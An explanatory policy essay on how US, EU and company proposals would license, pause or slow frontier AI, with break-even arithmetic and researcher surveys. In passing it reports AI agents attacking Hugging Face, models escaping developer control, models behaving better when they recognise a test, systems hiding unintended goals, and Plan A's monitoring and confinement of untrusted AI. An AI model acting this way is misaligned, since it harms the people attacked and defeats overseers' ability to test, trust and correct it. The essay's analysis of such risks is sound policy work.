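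Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the secretary act without going to a judge first.

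### What a licence would have to get right

A licence reduces risk only if the rule covers the dangerous models, the tests detect them, and a competent and independent regulator blocks them. Suppose a rule covers 80 per cent of dangerous models, tests detect half of those, and the regulator blocks three quarters of the ones detected. If all the models are equally dangerous and nobody replaces a blocked one, licensing removes 80% × 50% × 75% = 30 per cent of the risk. If licensing costs 30 units and a catastrophe costs 10,000, licensing breaks even when the probability of catastrophe without it is 1 per cent.

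If the tests detected only one dangerous model in ten, the licence would remove 6 per cent of the risk and would break even at a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who put the chance at 2 per cent would switch from supporting the licence to opposing it, without changing their view of the danger. An expert who put it at 10 per cent would still support the licence, and a sceptic at 0.1 per cent would still oppose it.

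The quality of the tests, the choice of threshold and the competence of the regulator don't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. The size of the risk does matter when deciding whether the added safety justifies the harm to smaller firms and to innovation. Experts with opposite forecasts could therefore settle much of the argument about licensing without discussing their forecasts.

### Whether tests can recognise a dangerous model

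Testers can measure some dangerous abilities fairly well. Britain's AI Security Institute can say how far a model gets through a 32-step attack on a simulated network, and a regulator could refuse to approve a model that got too far.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that testing a model by itself reveals much about safety. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they give the example of asking a model to write a persuasive email. The model can't determine whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so they would put most of the defence elsewhere, such as in email filters. Their objection is weaker for models that can guide someone through building a dangerous virus, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for that.

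A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that models get harder to oversee and understand as they become more powerful. She supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. If she is right, a single approval is weak protection and inspectors need to keep returning.

Approval before release can also come too late. OpenAI had not released the model behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a similar gap in a bill that two House members introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, but only if the incident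 happened outside structured testing and involved a system offered to others. To prevent such attacks, a licence would have to cover training and internal use, which would require much closer supervision of companies.

### Where to draw the line

Most proposals base their threshold on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. This is useful because officials can know the number before the model exists. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports a threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth as high, for the House version of Representative Casar and Senator Sanders's bill.

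Compute thresholds become outdated because developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the compute needed for it halves every year. After two years a developer could reach it with 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and after five years with an eighth of that. Under the bill, officials could raise the thresholds by rule to exempt models that had become ordinary, but they couldn't lower them to keep covering a dangerous ability as it came to require less compute. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would have a secretary adjust the threshold every year.

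Thresholds based on money protect small firms but can also exempt new ones with capable systems. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to companies that develop very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The shutdown bill would cover an operator only if it had earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year, so a company's first product would be exempt for a year however capable it was.

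A threshold could instead refer to what a model can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say existing models already do. Constantin reports that Max Hodak, who argued against a pause at the DealBook Summit, thinks today's models count as AGI. Specific tests avoid this vagueness, but the rule then depends on how good the tests are.

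### Who would decide

Regulators need technical skill and independence from both politicians and the industry. The voluntary system that President Trump set up in June 2026 suggests how hard independence would be to achieve. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to qualify for review. The government and the developer then choose which "trusted partners" get early access, and Mondaq's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. In a September letter released by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the review framework.

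The FRONTIER Act would give the job to an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The department already has to defend its record on chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

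A company out of favour with the government might fear the opposite problem. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the government used export controls to do this. These reports don't show that the suspension was a reprisal, but the suspension does show that the government can already stop a model without a licensing law. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid any other agency or official to suspend a model and would leave the decision to a judge, which would protect the company as well as the public.

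Private evaluators have their own conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that often failed models might still lose clients. The FRONTIER Act would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

The act would also leave the verifiers to settle the dispute about risk. They would have to judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk", which is a break-even test. If a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a verifier who puts the remaining chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent would expect a loss of $100 billion and fail the model. Another verifier could read the same test results, put the chance at 0.01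 per cent, expect a loss of $1 billion and pass it. Developers would therefore have a reason to hire verifiers who think the risk is low.

### Cost and capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. In AI, the usual complaint is that big developers will use fear of catastrophe to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. TVW reports sceptics' concern that talk of doomsday could produce rules that favour the largest companies. Such rules would add to the central control that LeCun fears.

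This could happen because approval has fixed costs. If approval cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a company that earned $5 billion and 40 per cent of the revenue of one that earned $50 million. Smaller developers would also lose more from a delay if they had only one product to sell.

Supporters reply that small firms would be exempt. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it would cover only a "handful of companies". Any developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on each new model. The yearly audit would apply only to those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, and the permanent verifier only to those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in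 AI spending. These tiers address most of the objection about fixed costs, but not LeCun's objection, because a licence held by only a few companies would still concentrate control of the strongest models.

Large companies can also capture a rule by weakening or blocking it, as Hendrycks accuses them of doing. Critics can therefore cite Anthropic's draft as evidence of either kind of capture, because it would burden rivals that reach Anthropic's size and its conditions for stopping a model are hard to meet.

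There are few reliable estimates of how much licensing would slow innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the effect of licensing a few frontier developers.

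### Preparing for failure instead

Narayanan and Kapoor group licensing with export controls and bans on open-weight models as attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They expect such attempts to fail as training gets cheaper, leaving society unprepared. Like the signatories of Nvidia's letter, they also worry about single points of failure. They would rather build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, by strengthening existing defences, sharing information about incidents and giving defenders good tools.

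The case for relying on resilience instead of licensing depends partly on how quickly AI develops. Hospitals, banks and software companies will have time to adapt to each new danger if AI changes the economy over decades, but they may not if Kokotajlo's group is right and AI starts improving itself within ten years. If Amodei is right that biology is harder to defend than software, a government could require approval only for models with dangerous biological capabilities and rely on resilience for most other risks.

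### Critics who think approval is too weak

Some people who rate the risk very high oppose licensing because they don't think anyone could issue a licence honestly. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that superintelligent AI built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". If so, no test result would justify approving such a system, so strict licensing would amount to a ban, and lax licensing would give official approval to a catastrophic system.

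Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency's rules could make that review an approval requirement.

Others complain that the current bills set the bar for intervention too high. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says that under the FRONTIER Act the government would see a lot but could "only act on large events". A developer would have to report a model that escaped its control even if nobody was hurt, but officials could not stop the model unless they also found an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, a safety group similarly told Roll Call that an earlier draft by the same sponsors did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

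Someone who, like Hendrycks, used to favour milder rules and now wants a pause might still vote for licensing as an improvement on current law, while Scher might see it as permission to continue AI development.

### The law at the end of 2026

No American law requires a frontier developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. The June executive order states that its review provisions do not authorize compulsory licensing. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says an earlier version gave the government 90 days for its review instead of 30. It also notes that many of these companies may find it hard to refuse review because the government is a major customer. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

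The accord that Trump signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary and relies on internal and external auditors. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same month, but such rules could require audits without requiring approval before release. Illinois's SB-315 makes audits compulsory but doesn't require companies to get permission to release a model.

The European Union comes closer to licensing. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Because it can do this only after the fact, the act does not create a licence in the strict sense either.

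| Arrangement | Status | What kind of rule it is |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force | Voluntary government testing |
| September accord | Signed | Voluntary audits |
| Illinois SB-315 | State law | Compulsory audits |
| EU AI Act | In force | Compulsory notification and risk assessment, with power to recall a model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Compulsory government testing |
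| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Registration and audits, with emergency power to suspend a model |
| Anthropic's draft | Proposed | Independent evaluation, with a judge able to halt a model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed | Ban and pause, then government review that could become a licence |

Congress may adopt something stronger in 2027. In September senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she also wants audits of recursive self-improvement and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

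## Pausing or slowing development

Unlike licensing, which would let a company continue once officials approved its model, a pause would hold back even companies whose models pass every test. Many supporters of a pause want this because they doubt that tests can find the most dangerous faults.

### Who would stop, and for how long

A company can pause without anyone's permission, but its rivals can carry on. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

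Several developers could agree to slow down together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a scheme in which developers would all pause if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In September 2026 the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws nevertheless asked the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

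An internationally verified halt would bind countries as well as companies, and each government could check that the others were complying. Supporters of an indefinite ban usually name conditions for lifting it, but researchers might never meet them.

### Proposals since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major developer did. In October 2025 the institute published the statement on superintelligence that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, which has no time limit. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that it has more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. The employees' petition of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier",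 asked for less. Its signatories want the US government to help build the tools for slowing down in case that becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The petition doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Amodei's first essay, in September, asked companies to start slowing down now without halting training.

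The later proposals won the companies' support partly because they asked for less.

### Similar estimates, different demands

Anyone who wants to stop or slow AI development has to argue that the danger is large and near, and that researchers would use the extra time to reduce it. They also have to argue that the restraint would bind everyone who matters, including China, and that enforcing it and waiting longer for AI's benefits would do less harm than the risk it removed. Only the claim about the danger concerns the size of the risk, and people who agree on it often disagree about the rest.

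*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known figures' p(doom) estimates but describes them as only roughly comparable, because some refer to extinction and others to any existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of human power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has the highest estimate listed, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

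| Person | Reported p(doom) | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | A worldwide halt |
| Dan Hendrycks | over 80% | An indefinite pause on the largest training runs |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | A slower pace |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A slower pace, but no pause |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | The same as Bengio |

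The two highest estimates go with the two most drastic demands. But Amodei's range includes Bengio's figure and overlaps with Hinton's, and he rejects any stop, while Bengio and Hinton signed a call for a prohibition. Their disagreement must come from the other three claims or from different ideas of what "doom" means.

### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he now wants an extra year or two.

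This argument supports a slowdown better than it supports a long halt. If researchers need capable models to learn about dangerous ones, a halt eventually leaves them studying systems that lack the faults they most need to understand. Constantin reports that Hendrycks would have companies use a pause for more modest work, which doesn't require stronger models: making existing models more reliable and secure, closing jailbreaks and backdoors, and helping repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

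Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a year or two is far too short. In July 2026 he told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and that he did not expect anyone to solve the safety problems in time. He gave three reasons for needing longer. A capable system with unintended goals might conceal them until it no longer had to, so developers can't rely on fixing each fault as it appears, the way OpenAI could after the Hugging Face attack. Getting from today's AI to superintelligence may take several changes of method, any of which could force researchers to start over. Safe training may also take longer, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without.

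Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers would finish the job even in ten years. He thinks they plausibly could if they first built trustworthy AI researchers at about human level and ran enormous numbers of them, so he prefers to let AI become much more capable before stopping development.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop AI development much sooner. Yudkowsky has long doubted that people could safely rely on AI systems they don't fully understand to work out how to control stronger ones. He and Kokotajlo both think the present course will probably end in disaster, but they disagree about whether expert-level AI's usefulness as a research assistant would outweigh its danger as a step towards superintelligence.

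Even people planning for a slowdown haven't settled how to use it. *The Scramble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "What do we do with the time we buy?" among its open questions. If there is no good answer, a pause only postpones the danger, whether that danger is large or small.

### Whether everyone would slow down

Companies often describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that they all slow down but does better by continuing, whatever the others do. According to a Fudan University summary, Anthropic called in a report for a way for leading laboratories to slow or pause training together. It concluded that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less, because its competitors would pull ahead.

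Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he thinks the companies exaggerate how much of this is a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. His argument is strongest for a company that believes its next model would add to the danger, because stopping would remove that contribution even if every rival continued.

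Karpf (2026), a historian of technology company manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the current race could produce the worst outcomes but objects to letting the companies set the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to go public, and has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Government control of the pace would answer much of this objection to voluntary coordination.

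Between countries, the main question is how China would react. Suppose American companies are a year away from a dangerous capability and Chinese companies are six months behind them. If the Americans halve their speed, they will need two years. If the Chinese companies keep their speed, they will get there in 18 months, so the American slowdown delays the capability by only six months. If the Chinese companies slow by a quarter, they will also need two years, and the delay is a full year. These figures are invented, but the length of the delay doesn't depend on how dangerous the capability is.

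AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China. Kokotajlo says in his interview that this is because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. The group therefore suggests that the United States could regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, arguing that no other country can currently produce a frontier model.

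Amodei is less confident. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He already supports export controls and also wants better protection against model theft.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and the worry about China is manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant country. The answer would show whether Amodei objects only because he doubts such a pause is achievable, or would reject even a perfectly enforced one.

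Amodei has given two reasons that would support not pausing. He expects great benefits from AI, and he believes people can build it safely, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build AI safely, or of why he is confident that he would notice if he were wrong.

A slowdown also needs something officials can measure. On ChinaTalk, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Kokotajlo suggests limiting what companies put into research instead, for example by requiring them to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20 per cent for research and development. Inspectors could check that without judging how capable a model is, though a company might still make its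 research more efficient.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an international slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes what the group would like to happen, and is not a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years.

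Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two governments could enforce a deal without trusting each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments would order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check.

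They would also have to find the chips already in use. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records would help locate the rest. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's inspectors could install and examine devices that monitor what the chips are doing.

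Engineers have not finished these devices, and Astral Codex Ten expects that to take one or two years. Even if serious work had begun when the plan came out, the devices would have been ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028, only six to 18 months before Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research. The group expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, so if it is right, time is a bigger obstacle than money.

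Under the agreement, companies would continue to develop AI below a ceiling on its abilities, and both countries would raise the ceiling at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level would then work on making superintelligence safe. Because people might not be able to trust these systems fully, the plan would confine them to data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies would monitor them. If they didn't find a solution, the pause could continue indefinitely.

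The group puts the probability that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even under the plan there would be a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If that means at least a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, the plan would cut the risk by at least 70 per cent.

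Someone could accept all of his estimates and still refuse to take the final step to superintelligence. The economists Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who would accept at most a 0.28 per cent risk of extinction in return for AI's benefits, far below 15 per cent. That planner would want the pause at expert level to last until the remaining risk was much smaller.

### How a pause could make things worse

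Some people who fear AI also fear what would happen if a pause failed. Kokotajlo mainly worries that computing power would keep growing during a pause. If the agreement then broke down, companies might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had. If the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year, and research sped up in proportion to computing power, ten times as much would shorten it to about five weeks. In practice extra chips probably bring diminishing returns, but people would still have less time to notice problems.

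Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres if the deal collapsed, so that both countries returned to where they started. This would be hard to arrange because the governments would have to give up some of their most valuable equipment just as they began to fear each other again.

Astral Codex Ten supports Plan A but gives further reasons not to make a slowdown too long. Arms control agreements often fail. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was in trouble by 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. China might use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed to develop a military AI in secret, though the project thinks this AI would take more than a decade to become decisive. A slowdown would also prolong other dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

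These arguments support limiting the length of a slowdown, but give little reason to reject a short one. If a short pause ended without agreement on what came next, however, companies would still have more computing power than before. Advocates of an immediate halt therefore have to explain how it would end as carefully as how it would begin.

### Hendrycks and Hodak on enforcement

At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Hendrycks and Max Hodak argued mainly about the downsides of a pause. Hendrycks would pause the biggest training runs but exempt voice models and systems like AlphaFold. He also argued that a pause would delay fewer medical advances than people assume. He said the leading companies other than Google make their money from coding, so they have few people working on healthcare, and some have one or none.

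If the staffing is as he described, few cures depend directly on those companies' current medical teams. But Amodei expects general AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If Amodei is right, much of the benefit would come from more capable models, and the number of people now working on healthcare is a poor measure of what would be lost in a pause.

Hodak's objection about a surveillance state is less persuasive when a pause covers only the largest training runs. Inspectors would have to watch large data centres, which Kokotajlo's group estimates contain about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI, but they wouldn't need to read anyone's messages or search anyone's home computer.

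The objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts. Chips and training methods improve every year, so a model that needs a huge data centre today may later need only a university laboratory's equipment. Astral Codex Ten concedes that verified agreements would then be impossible, since anyone could hide a few machines, and that preventing this improvement altogether might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A is meant to finish before that happens. Hendrycks's pause has no end date, so its supporters would eventually have to choose between accepting much more intrusive monitoring and keeping a limit on large training runs that no longer prevented dangerous ones.

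Two people with the same p(doom) could disagree about that choice because one values privacy more or trusts governments less.

### The case against a pause if catastrophe is unlikely

Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has a simpler objection. In the break-even model, at a low enough probability of catastrophe, a pause that delays large benefits isn't worthwhile, even if every country joins and nobody cheats.

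If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, society already has much of the time that a pause is supposed to provide, which gives them another reason to oppose one. LeCun's objection to central control would also apply to an agreement between two governments, although Plan A aims to prevent such control by requiring companies to publish their research methods and letting competitors catch up.

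In his reply to Amodei, David Sacks raised the possibility that product liability, which lets people sue over harm from faulty products, could work instead. It would let development continue and make companies pay for the damage they cause. Amodei wants to keep liability but says it isn't enough by itself.

Supporters of Plan A answer the complaint about lost benefits by forecasting that the American economy will grow by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s even with the slowdown. Astral Codex Ten says this is faster than the future that opponents of regulation imagine. The forecast assumes that AI will soon become very powerful, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the argument for the plan is wrong if AI is on course to produce only a few interesting innovations in the 2040s.

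### What surveys show about danger and pace

Surveys of researchers' views on both the danger of AI and the pace of its development can help show how closely the two opinions are connected. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covered 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 38.4 per cent preferred faster progress than the current rate, 34.7 per cent preferred slower progress, and 26.9 per cent preferred the current speed. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

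These totals don't show whether the respondents who wanted slower progress were the ones who feared catastrophe, but they do set a minimum for how often the two opinions diverged. Grace and colleagues gave most questions to only some of the participants, and 1,321 answered that version of the extinction question. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, while only 34.7 per cent wanted slower progress. If the groups who answered each question were alike, at least 3 to 16 per cent of researchers must have seen a risk that high and still not wanted to slow down. The 3 per cent figure is small enough to be a result of chance.

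AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power had doubled to 10 per cent. The average was 18.3 per cent, and about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 per cent. Researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 previously. They had become more worried and expected such machines sooner, but neither change shows how many of them had come to favour slower progress.

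About 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the organisers removed people they had contacted by mistake. The organisers think the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it found people to invite. The survey also took place before the Hugging Face attack and the recent calls for a slowdown.

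The choice of respondents can change the result far more than a year of news does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the median among researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend a discussion of AI risk are likely to be worried already, and the question also specified that AI development would continue unimpeded.

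Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5 per cent wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* treats the result as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners.

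In the same poll, 54.9 per cent wanted AI development slowed or halted, but only 29.1 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be negative. So at least a quarter of those polled wanted this without expecting a bad outcome overall. Some of them may have been thinking of misuse by people, which 37.9 per cent called the biggest risk of the next ten years, compared with 20.4 per cent who chose AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

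Among respondents, 63.7 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so at least 9 per cent of all respondents held this view without supporting a slowdown or a halt.

The survey had only 103 respondents, so the share who wanted to slow or halt development would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. Nearly half lived in Europe, and some had published only preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. The increase from 34.7 per cent in 2023 doesn't reliably measure a change in opinion, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. Playtech doesn't report whether the answers on risk and on pace were correlated. Cybernews could check this using the answers it already has, although with so few respondents it could detect only a fairly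 strong relationship.

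## How policymakers merge the two disagreements

Policymakers have to act while experts still disagree about both how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, and they can mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. If they choose a policy based only on a forecast of the risk, they overlook what the policy would achieve and what its drawbacks would be. They can also make the reverse mistake, judging how likely a disaster is by how much they like the policy meant to prevent it.

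People often leave out premises that they hold and could defend, so a short statement isn't proof of a mistake. The omission matters when the missing premise could change the conclusion.

### The race with China

In 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could step in if an AI danger got out of control. Vance's reply, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), began "I don't know". He worried that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans would end up "enslaved" to AI that China controlled.

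This is a reasonable worry about a pause, and Vance could hold it however dangerous he thought AI was. But Douthat had asked about intervention in general, and Vance answered only about a pause. China's choices affect whether a pause would work, but they have much less effect on whether the US government can make a company report an escaped model, or shut down a runaway system in an American data centre. As Axios points out, a shutdown in the United States wouldn't protect anyone from a Chinese system, but it would still deal with the American one.

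The Pentagon claimed more broadly in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report on a survey by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes the sentence.

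Even if the claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment is true, it doesn't settle whether a particular precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a year's delay would do 100 units of harm and imperfect alignment would do 40. A week-long safety test would do about 2 units of harm through delay, but if it removed a tenth of the harm from imperfect alignment, it would prevent 4. The test would be worth doing even though delay is the larger risk overall. The Pentagon may well accept this, since the defence law for the 2026 fiscal year provides for a standard framework for assessing models. An official who cited the strategy as a reason to skip a test would be confusing the question of which risk is larger with the question of whether the test is worthwhile.

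President Trump also stresses the importance of beating China. TVW reports that he has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI. The race with China is a reason to avoid rules that slow American developers a lot, but anyone who cites it against a state rule needs to show that the rule would slow them.

### Doubt and concern as complete arguments

An official who doubts that AI could cause extinction has a good reason to reject a measure that would prevent only extinction. But many AI rules have other purposes. In the institute's survey, 72 per cent of people put misuse by adversaries among the three greatest threats from AI to national security, and 51 per cent put automated disinformation there. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still want rules about both.

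One respondent complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and so limited innovation. But particular rules, rather than attention to a risk, slow developers down, and some rules do so much more than others.

Most respondents put the chance that AI would cause extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Yet of the 42 who answered an optional section on cybersecurity, 93 per cent wanted some kind of regulatory standard for AI-related cyber risks. They disagreed about which kind, with 36 per cent preferring basic federal rules combined with rules for each industry, 31 per cent preferring industry rules alone, and 26 per cent preferring compulsory federal rules for all industries.

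People who agree that AI poses a serious danger can still disagree about what to do. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would ban superintelligence, while Amodei rejects even a pause. Sanders and Casar may have good reasons to think a ban would work, but they need those reasons as well as the warnings about AI to justify it.

Critics of the warnings sometimes make the same leap. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if governments accepted even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the implications would be drastic, and governments should consider stopping AI development. In the break-even model, the hypothetical pause was still not worth its cost at that level of risk. Although Narayanan and Kapoor say only that governments should consider stopping, anyone who expects a risk estimate to lead to a halt has a reason to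 dispute the estimate when they could argue against the halt.

### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

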